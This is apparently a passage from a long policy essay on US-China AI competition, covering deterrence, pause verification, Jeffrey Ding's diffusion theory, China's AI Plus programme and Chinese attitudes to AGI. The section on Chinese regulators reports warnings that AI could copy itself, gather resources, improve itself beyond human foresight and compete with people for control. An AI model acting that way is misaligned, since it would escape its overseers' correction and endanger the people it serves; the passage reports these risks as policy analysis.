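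Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better defences would make the stand-off less safe. If a project became secure against hackers and saboteurs, rivals could stop it only with missiles, and one false report about a data centre could start a war. They also expect better chips and methods to reduce the need for huge data centres, so deterrence would help for only a limited time. They are undecided on whether governments should try deterrence.

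Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a rival has less reason to panic if it can see a project and could stop it. Making an American project safe from theft, as Aschenbrenner's guarded site is meant to do, would therefore also make it look more threatening to Beijing.

### The reply that a lead buys safety

Racers answer the safety argument by saying that only the leading country can slow down without falling behind. Rendall and his colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work. If America were 12 months ahead, it could stop for six months to correct a dangerous fault and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner also expected the lead to bring bargaining power, which Washington could use to set up an international safety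 regime on its own terms. Amodei applies the same reasoning in his rule that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two more arguments that racers could make. First, researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control such models. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose. Second, if a safe AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, each year of delay would deprive people of those benefits.

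A government that gave up its lead would have less room to pause or proceed carefully unless its rival also slowed down, and critics of racing who ignore this avoid a serious objection. But the argument for racing also assumes that America can keep its lead and would choose to use it for safety.

Keeping the lead could be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a common five-level scale of computer security, on which experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. Keeping out the most capable states would take level five. If Chinese spies can copy a finished model, a year's lead could disappear in a day. If they can't, Beijing has more reason to attack, by Katzke and Futerman's argument. A lead long enough for Americans to feel safe slowing down would also be the most likely to frighten China.

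The leading country must also want to be careful. Rendall and his colleagues complain that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's rejection of Amodei's call for a slower pace supports their complaint. Another president might decide differently, and companies can still slow down on their own, but Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government that values safety over a longer lead.

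Rendall and his colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for bargaining with China. As they read it, America would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. This objection is weaker against an earlier deal in which Washington offers something Beijing wants, such as chips, in return for inspections. A lead could help with such a deal but would not have to be decisive.

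### The reply that nobody could verify a pause

Advocates of racing also argue that a pause would bind only the side that kept its word, so a hidden Chinese project could overtake American companies that had stopped training larger models. Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this doubt and call a moratorium without verification "toothless".

Katzke and Futerman agree that promises alone would not be enough when a country's survival is at stake. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to prove that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. They think this makes a treaty on AI in general unlikely to succeed, since armies and companies use much the same systems. They think a treaty on superintelligence alone would be easier, because it would cover only the very largest training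 projects, whose construction is visible by satellite, and no economy would yet depend on the result. A country could protect its secrets by keeping military AI in separate buildings. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would help catch cheating.

The checks would not have to be perfect, either. Under these payoffs, Washington should hold back if it sees even a 12 per cent chance that Beijing is also holding back. But this threshold is low only because the payoffs treat defeat as slightly worse than a mutual race. An American official who regards Chinese domination as a catastrophe would want a probability closer to the 93 per cent in the table, and inspectors would find that level of assurance much harder to provide.

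The checks would also become less reliable with time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and his colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chinese labs are already within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, which suggests that a hidden project might not need the largest data centres. A verified pause is not a permanent solution, but it would probably hold for some years, which may be long enough for useful safety work.

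Rendall and his colleagues also propose giving away safety research, which requires neither trust nor inspections. No government wants a rival's superintelligence to escape control, so each gains if the others know how to prevent it. Sharing the research would therefore make sense even if China were racing as hard as it could. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so officials would have to decide which ones to share.

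### The premises each side needs

Advocates who say America must race have to show either that China will race whatever America does, or that losing would be so terrible that almost any doubt about Chinese restraint justifies racing. To establish that racing would also be safe, they have to show that America could build a long lead without suffering theft or attack, and would then use it carefully. Proof that China has mobilized would support only the claim that China will race whatever America does, and only if American restraint could not persuade Beijing to stop.

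Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if both governments would rather have no superintelligence than be the only one to build it. Their argument about war also depends on Beijing taking superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. Critics who believe that China's leaders have little interest in AGI therefore cannot easily use the argument about war today. They can still use the trust dilemma, in which evidence of Beijing's low interest is a reason for restraint.

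Verification and deterrence both depend on a superintelligence project being large and easy to find, so that inspectors could detect a Chinese project and saboteurs could reach it. If a small hidden laboratory could build superintelligence, neither method would be reliable, but the United States would also have much less reason to build a megaproject.

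## The case that spreading AI matters more than inventing it first

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading important technologies through their whole economies, which takes decades, and that inventing them first matters much less. Americans who want to race to AGI assume instead that the country that builds it first will quickly become more powerful. If Ding is right, a Chinese AGI project would be less dangerous than many Americans fear, and an American one would achieve less than its supporters hope.

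### General-purpose technologies and leading sectors

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. He defines these as technologies that keep improving, have uses across the economy and work together with other advances, according to Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) in a set of reviews titled *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Nearly every business is therefore a possible user, as Ding points out in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*.

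Ding opposes the theory that power goes to the country that dominates a leading sector, a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. The historian Paul Kennedy helped popularize this view, according to the IMF's (2024) review of Ding's book. In this theory, a country that dominates such an industry early earns near-monopoly profits and turns them into wider power. The gains come soon after the invention and go mostly to a few firms. Ding argues that the gains come late and reach most of the economy, so counting inventions or famous companies can mislead people about which country will gain power.

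Electricity shows why the gains come late. Power stations began selling current in American cities in the early 1880s. At first, most factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, so they saved little. Larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and American manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

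A change like that needs many competent engineers in ordinary firms, so Ding emphasizes education and training. He thinks countries pull ahead when their institutions teach the relevant skills widely and keep researchers in touch with industry. Ding, who grew up in Iowa City, told Kaiser Kuo (2025) in the podcast *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that leadership depends less on a country's "Silicon Valleys" than on the channels connecting them to its "Iowa Cities".

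### American manufacturing from 1870 to 1914

One of Ding's main cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, between about 1870 and 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most glamorous new industries. It had the world's best chemists, and by 1913 its firms made most synthetic dyes. On the leading-sector theory, Germany was a strong candidate to become the next dominant economy.

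Ding attributes the American success to machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and to the "American system" of building products from interchangeable parts. Federal armouries had developed the system for guns before the Civil War. Makers of sewing machines adopted it, then makers of bicycles and later cars. These industries all had to cut metal precisely, so a better milling machine built for one soon helped the others.

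The skills spread too. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and the "mechanic arts". Over the following decades, these colleges and other technical schools trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, few of them famous. Wei and Solingen note that even in chemistry, where German scientists excelled, Americans gained more by applying basic chemical processes across many industries. American output per person passed Britain's around 1900, decades after the new methods had begun to spread.

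The United States also had more land, coal and iron than its rivals and a much larger home market, so machine tools cannot explain everything. Ding's case of Japan is a better test, because there the leading-sector theory's prediction failed. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other advanced industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly, which produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

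David Kang, another reviewer, thinks that China is likely to catch up and that Japan never was. Population is one reason to take the difference seriously. Japan had half as many people as the United States in 1990, so it would have needed twice the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per person. It could spread technology badly for a long time and still have the larger economy.

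### China's diffusion deficit

Ding (2024) applied the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technologies than at spreading them. His shorter version of the argument, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), compares China with the Soviet Union. In one study of nine fields of technology, the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them.

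China scores well on patents, scientific papers and research spending. But it ranked 83rd in the world on a United Nations agency's index of access to computers and telecommunications, 67 places behind the United States. Ding found Chinese businesses slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. He treats high-speed rail and mobile payments, which spread very quickly in China, as exceptions.

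For AI, he counted the universities that could train an average AI engineer, meaning those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. China had 29 and the United States had 159. He also found too few exchanges between Chinese companies and universities, which slows the adoption of new methods.

These measures are useful, but some are dated. The university count predates ChatGPT, and a single conference paper shows that a university employs a researcher, which is weak evidence of how well it teaches engineers. The point about robots is more dated. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts 2,027,200 robots in Chinese factories in 2024, against 393,700 in American ones. China also has far more factory workers, so these totals do not show which country uses more robots per worker, but they make it hard to describe Chinese factories as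 generally reluctant to buy robots.

Ding concluded that China was much less likely to keep rising than most assessments suggested. He advised Washington to worry less about China overtaking it in technology and more about China as a "peaking power", a country that might become dangerous because its growth was running out.

### What a crash programme could decide

If the theory applies to AI, neither a Chinese nor an American crash programme would matter very much. Suppose that Beijing pooled its chips and researchers and built AGI a year before any American company. American labs would probably follow before long, as Chinese labs now follow American ones. Both countries would then spend many years training people, rewriting software and reorganizing offices and hospitals, and over that time better schools or more flexible companies would matter much more than a one-year lead. The same would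 be true if the Americans came first. A secret American project would also have the disadvantage of keeping the technology from the engineers who would have to spread it.

Ding writes that the country that pioneers a method has an advantage in adopting it, since much of the knowledge needed to use it stays with the people who developed it. But adoption also depends on other things, and countries can adopt what others invented. By one estimate he cites, more than 90 per cent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

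The USCC heard much of this in testimony from Ding (2023) in February 2023, 21 months before it recommended an AGI programme. He said his argument concerned long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways countries gain influence from science. That September, Ding (2023) told the Senate's intelligence committee that his argument also had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

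This limit matters because the strongest claims for racing are about weapons. Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence with the technology that beat Iraq in 1991, and the atomic bomb shifted power without first spreading through anyone's economy. Diffusion theory is a good reply to the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate world trade, but it doesn't answer the claim that AGI will be able to disable an enemy's missiles.

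Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but thinks Ding's theory is "purely retrospective", because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He also doubts that politicians will act on a theory in which shifts of power begin decades before anyone notices them.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

Ding did take up the military argument in May 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028. He replied in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which compares the company to a church and questions seven of its assumptions.

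Ding began with the timeline. In January 2025 Dario Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now his company, Anthropic, was writing about 2028. Ding joked that people had been telling him AGI was two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. His point about the field's forecasting record is fair, but Amodei's forecast had not yet failed when Ding wrote, and it had slipped by only about a year.

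The delay matters to him because policy depends on it. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the contest won't be decided in a brief window. The drawbacks of chip controls, which give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, would also look larger relative to their benefits.

Anthropic had written that new abilities in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones could reach the battlefield "in weeks, not years". Ding answered with his research on electrification, which he found had transformed armed forces over decades, more through communications, transport and logistics than through eye-catching weapons. He added that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of how much the war in Ukraine had sped up weapons development, and that AI's role in drones has been overhyped.

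Evidence from the American armed forces suggests that both sides exaggerate. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that approving a model for secret military work can take more than 12 months. Graylin also cites reports that Americans planned their recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old. That is much longer than the weeks Anthropic describes, but much shorter than the decades armies took to make full use of electricity.

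Of AI's military uses, hacking fits the comparison with electricity least well, because a model that finds software flaws needs no new factories or vehicles. Ding says he isn't convinced AI helps attackers more than defenders. He points to the browser maker Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws and found many of its systems fairly well protected. But Mozilla is only one careful software company, and a water utility might be less well protected.

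Anthropic's fear of a close race also rests on the idea that China would then adopt AI faster than America. Ding replied that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies such as Alibaba. Without cloud computing, most businesses would need their own machines to run AI models, which makes AI harder to adopt.

He was equally doubtful about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between industry and the armed forces. In a paper due to appear in the journal *Security Studies*, which his readers could not yet check, he compares how efficiently the two countries use the same technologies, facilities and personnel for military and civilian purposes, and finds China well behind. Graylin, who is also sceptical of Anthropic's picture of a race, thinks that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays than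 American ones. Both claims could be true, since China could approve a model faster and still be worse at using it.

Ding conceded that the Party might well see a dangerous new Chinese model before anyone else, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government. But he thought it was unclear whether those rules cover AI labs.

### Whether AI that improves AI breaks the pattern

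Past general-purpose technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and redesign their work around them. AI itself might do some of that learning and redesigning. It might also help build its own successors, in which case a small lead could grow while rivals were still copying older models. In their review, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread.

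Ding concedes in ChinAI that AI "could be different" if it speeds up its own improvement. He answers with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code the AI had written, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and checking the results. If a tiny team at a leading AI company had to reorganize this much, he argues, an army or a national economy will take far longer to adapt. One reader who admired his book replied that, apart from a single sentence, he had dismissed the possibility of rapid self-improvement. The criticism is mostly fair, because the experiment shows that people must adapt to AI but is little evidence of how fast AI can improve itself.

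The AI companies' figures for 2026 give the objection some support. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

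An outside test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

The old pattern is easier to see outside the labs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Even in programming, the work AI does best, the gains are smaller by the time they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only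 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

All of this is consistent with AI research speeding up inside a few companies while everyone else adopts AI slowly. Ding would then be right about economies, but it would still be unclear whether a lab could turn its lead directly into power, through hacking or weapons design, before the rest of the country had learned to use its models. If faster research does extend these companies' lead, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen. It had not widened by May 2026, when CAISI's estimate was close to the average since 2023. But most of the rise in AI-led research that Anthropic reports may have come after that, so it is too early to judge.

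### AI Plus and its targets

China's main AI programme fits Ding's theory much better than the American picture of a race to AGI. The government announced the AI Plus initiative in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council turned it into a plan with targets. The plan calls for AI to be deeply integrated into six areas by 2027, including science, industry, consumer goods and government. It aims for 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by that year and 90 per cent by 2030, but does not define adoption, so officials will easily be able to claim success.

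American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* notes that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies set manufacturing goals to meet by 2027, including three to five general industrial models in use, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel, cars and medicines. American Affairs advises treating these numbers as signs of Beijing's priorities, with local officials left to work out the details. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 mentions AI more than 50 times, nearly five times as often as its predecessor. Its promise to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" is competitive, but the competition is over applying AI.

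Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* expands on Kyle Chan's view that China is competing on efficiency and adoption, and adds a third contest over putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. It attributes the Chinese approach partly to policy, including AI Plus, and partly to necessity, since Chinese companies cannot buy as many advanced chips or spend as much as American ones. That necessity weakens any claim that Beijing has chosen a wiser strategy, because China's choice doesn't show whether a country with plenty of chips would have done the same.

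Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, is more impressed. He argues that AI has no finish line and that what matters is how widely and effectively each country uses it. By that measure he thinks China is doing well, with "good enough" AI used at a very large scale. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. He also puts the gap between the leading models at two or three months, much shorter than in the broad comparisons.

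Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a trust dilemma in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. He writes that America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares. The comparison's weakness is that it assumes a lone hunter cannot catch the stag. Advocates of a race believe America could build superintelligence alone, and the comparison is not evidence against that belief.

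Surveys have not found a clear Chinese lead in AI adoption. CSIS compares conflicting results from Microsoft, the consultancy McKinsey and the software company SAS.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organizations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
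| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The SAS survey also found that American organizations were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, so more Chinese companies may have been trying it than relying on it. CSIS calculated that Microsoft's percentages would still mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The surveys all predate most of AI Plus, and none measures whether AI made anyone more productive.

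HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of a paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, describes a factory in Liuzhou where the robot maker UBTECH reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. The city government had invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) to bring the company into the local car industry. The example shows how quickly Chinese firms can make a new product with local government money, but not how useful the robots are to the factories that buy them. Chen and Rithmire also found that AI use remained concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, which is the kind of unevenness Ding would expect.

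### From a critique of racing to a diffusion race

Ding's argument gave Americans a reason to feel less threatened by China. Others have since accepted his view that spreading AI matters more than inventing it, but rejected his finding that China is bad at spreading technology. They claim that China is good at it and that America must race to catch up.

CSIS lists several versions of this argument. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu argued that AGI was distracting American companies while China concentrated on practical uses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare wanted American policy to move closer to China's. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the United States was "racing toward the wrong finish line". An essay in American Affairs states the argument most directly. It faults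 Americans for judging the contest by model scores and progress towards AGI, the measures on which they do best, and argues that the United States should compete for leadership in AI with a clear understanding of how Beijing organizes its spread.

The picture of a state-mobilized China is more accurate for AI adoption than for AGI. China's AI Plus initiative has deadlines, and local officials have reasons to meet them. But its targets don't show how much adoption has happened, and the surveys do not support the claim that China is ahead. CSIS itself considers it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion.

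Calling the spread of AI a race is also misleading, because one country's gain is usually not another's loss. If Chinese hospitals read scans more accurately, American hospitals are no worse off, and may be able to buy the software. The two countries do compete for export markets, influence over technical standards and in military uses of AI, and cheaper Chinese factories could take customers from American manufacturers. But most of these rivalries resemble ordinary trade competition, in which several countries can do well at once.

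The new claim also calls for different policies. A country that wants to spread AI needs engineers, cheap computing, common standards and models that anyone can adapt. Brookings suggests grants and subsidized computing for American open-source models. None of this requires a secret laboratory or the priority ratings the USCC wanted, and a process that takes decades gives Congress little reason to grant emergency powers. The theory therefore counts against an AGI megaproject, though some people use the diffusion race to argue for one.

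A contest of this kind would also be hard to score, because companies in each country use the other's technology. Airbnb runs its customer service partly on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from Moonshot. Both count as American adoption of AI but also help a Chinese developer.

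## Whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI

AI Plus's targets for the use of AI don't show whether Beijing also wants AGI, because a government could push today's models into every factory while working towards something much more powerful. Chinese statements seem mixed, partly because they come from different people. Company founders talk openly about AGI, ministries and provinces use the term in some of their funding schemes, and Party leaders hardly use it.

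### What the Party leaders have written

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. It was the first time the two dozen or so people who run the Party had used the term. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that they must have discussed human-level AI, since everyone was talking about it. The Skeptic answers with a commentary published a couple of months later in the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily. Its author explained the Politburo's phrase by contrasting AI that does one task with AI that does several, and thought the second kind was still at an early stage.

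The Skeptic has the stronger argument in this exchange. Chinese officials rely on such commentaries to learn how to carry out a Politburo decision, so the article is good evidence of what the leaders wanted done, whatever they said in private.

Xi was more specific in April 2025, when he led a Politburo study session on AI. China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to use its "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", rely on itself and "prioritize application-oriented development". Writers who describe China as mobilized for AI can fairly quote the first phrase, because Xi was applying the whole-of-nation idea directly to AI. But he linked it to practical uses and independence from foreign suppliers.

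The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets China's national priorities for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the text, the term AGI had not appeared in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads "exploring" as a hedge. On this reading, Beijing is not convinced that enlarging today's models is the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie its strategy to a disputed concept.

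The planners' wording on other technologies supports that reading. They demanded "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, industrial machine tools, basic software and several other fields, and told the state to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve them. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the "extraordinary measures" with China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Trivium, which reads the text more closely, places the phrase in a section on reducing dependence on foreign technology. Better chips would help a Chinese AGI project, but the planners did not describe AGI as something the country must achieve.

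The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, while the new one concentrates on using it to raise productivity. This fits Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu's view that China is focused on practical uses. Even a short clause can still matter, because priorities in these plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting officials, as a participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out. A governor who wants a national post now has a reason to support AGI research, though a much stronger one to support factories that use AI.

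### Xi's speech and the security minister's article

In July 2026, Xi told foreign guests at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was comparable to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He then summed up China's own policy as the AI Plus initiative, support for innovation, and rules to keep AI safe. He mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence in his account of that policy or in his four proposals to other countries.

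A speech to foreigners might hide ambitions that Beijing discusses at home. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote for Chinese officials in an article published in the magazine China Cyberspace on 13 September, and had no reason to sound peaceful. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of great-power rivalry. But when he set out the Party's policy for developing AI, he repeated Xi's formula from April 2025, including nationwide mobilization, self-reliance and "an application-oriented approach" (trans. Cowhig 2026). Chen was more hostile to the United States than Xi was in his speech, but he described the same aims.

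Chen listed six dangers of AI, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces at length. Enemies could flood China with fake news, automate hacking and steal secrets. Countries that lead in AI could use export restrictions and closed systems to hold others back. Opaque algorithms could disrupt how officials govern society, and armies with better algorithms could see and strike more precisely. The list does not include a superintelligence escaping human control or a rival gaining permanent power by building one.

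His remedies were also familiar. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he wanted more research on the basic principles of AI, on chips and on software, as well as shared pools of data and a platform to monitor risks. A country would need all of these whether it wanted AGI or only better factories and defences.

Analysts disagreed about how urgent the article was. According to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026), which relays a Guardian report, the law professor Henry Gao concluded that Beijing treats AI safety more as a contest with enemies than as a shared human problem. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Chen wanted Beijing to move faster in using AI to find software flaws and defend against new kinds of attackers. But their readings are compatible, and both describe a government that fears falling behind in security.

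### Fear of losing control

However, Chinese regulators have written about something close to superintelligence, and their language has become stronger each year. The documents come from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how the language changed between the first two documents.

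- In September 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control.
- In September 2025 it added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted a principle of preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected to threats to human survival.
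- In September 2026, in the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it wrote that AI was already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It called for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process might outrun human foresight and control.

These passages show that at least some people in the Chinese state have thought seriously about very powerful AI. ChinaTalk's Believer goes further and argues that people who did not believe in transformative AI would have no reason to worry about it. That is a sound argument that they believe in it, but people can fear a technology without planning to build it, as when a health ministry prepares for engineered viruses.

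The documents are also limited evidence of what China's leaders intend, because of who drafted them. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote the 2026 version with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. These drafters may understand AI better than the Politburo does, but they do not decide what the country builds. In the 2026 version they also called AI innovation and development the first priority, so their worries have not led them to propose a pause.

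The Party leadership has adopted only part of the committee's position. Xi's demand for human control resembles the committee's, but Xi and Chen do not mention self-improving AI when they set out China's policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" is reasonable, since the committee's warnings could persuade the leaders either to restrain research on self-improving AI or to make sure that China does it first.

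### Ministries and provinces

Lower levels of government use the term AGI more freely, but usually to describe modest projects. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a new funding round. Its projects were to build data centres with 1,024 AI processors by 2025, at a time when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The ministry put AGI in the same programme as humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

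Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that these pooled computing power and data, and supported approaches beyond language models, such as brain-inspired AI and systems that reason about cause and effect. The Skeptic replies that the detailed text dealt mostly with health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Local officials have good reason to put a national slogan on projects they already wanted, so a programme's name is poor evidence of its purpose. The number of processors is better evidence, and 1,024 processors are too few to train a leading model.

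Some officials and advisers sound more ambitious. Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was passing from "weak AI to strong AI". He called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. His views carry weight, but his laboratory would benefit from a larger AI budget, as Altman's company would have in 2017. The Skeptic counters with Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science and technology commission, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". As the Believer replies, that may be diplomacy.

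### What the founders want

The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot, Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin, are both aiming for AGI, which Yang called "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and on how to keep it under control, with the aim of leading the world.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI, which he described as AI with more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a company that achieved this would create the world's largest industry. That reasoning could apply to a company in any country, and it does not depend on beating the United States.

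Some Chinese executives and investors have been skeptical about AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. 01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, has retreated from building its own foundation models. Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, had dismissed believers in AGI as delusional, but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe".

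Talking about AGI helps Chinese founders attract researchers and investors, as it does American ones. Their statements deserve the same skepticism as Altman's until they spend money on the goal. By 2026 at least one of them had promised to do so. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), Tang told employees in July 2026 that Zhipu would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, under a "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including work to understand how AI models reach their decisions.

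This is the clearest evidence of a Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence, since Aschenbrenner expected self-improving AI to turn AGI into superintelligence. But Zhipu's revenue is far too small to cover such sums, so the company would need outside money. Tang announced the project to his own staff, and the report does not connect it with any order from Beijing. Two months later the standards committee was warning about this kind of research. Some people in the Chinese state therefore seem to fear self-improving AI, while at least one leading company is trying to build it.

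Attitudes lower down in the labs are less dramatic. Engineers told the Journal that they trailed American labs by months or more, so an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced.

### Whether American moves change Chinese aims

Critics of racing fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one. The USCC's November 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project does not seem to have had that effect quickly. When Xi discussed AI with the Politburo five months later, he stressed applications.

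A later American programme did come up in Chinese discussion of the Five-Year Plan. An article in Study Times, the journal of the Party's training school, explained the plan's "extraordinary measures" by citing "Project Genesis", apparently Trump's Genesis Mission, along with American and European laws that subsidize chipmaking. It described all of them as unconventional means of competing for future industries. This is a small example of the spiral that critics describe, because a Party writer used an American mobilization to justify a Chinese one. But the article was about technological self-reliance, and a writer who already wanted more state support would have looked for foreign precedents anyway.

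Staff reporters at the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied to Anthropic's May 2026 paper on a democratic lead with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article treated the paper as lobbying by an expensive company that feared cheap competitors. It noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000, and suggested that the company cut its prices instead. It neither claimed nor denied that China wanted AGI. It answered only the argument about markets, though a government preparing its public for a race to superintelligence might have wanted to answer the argument about power too.

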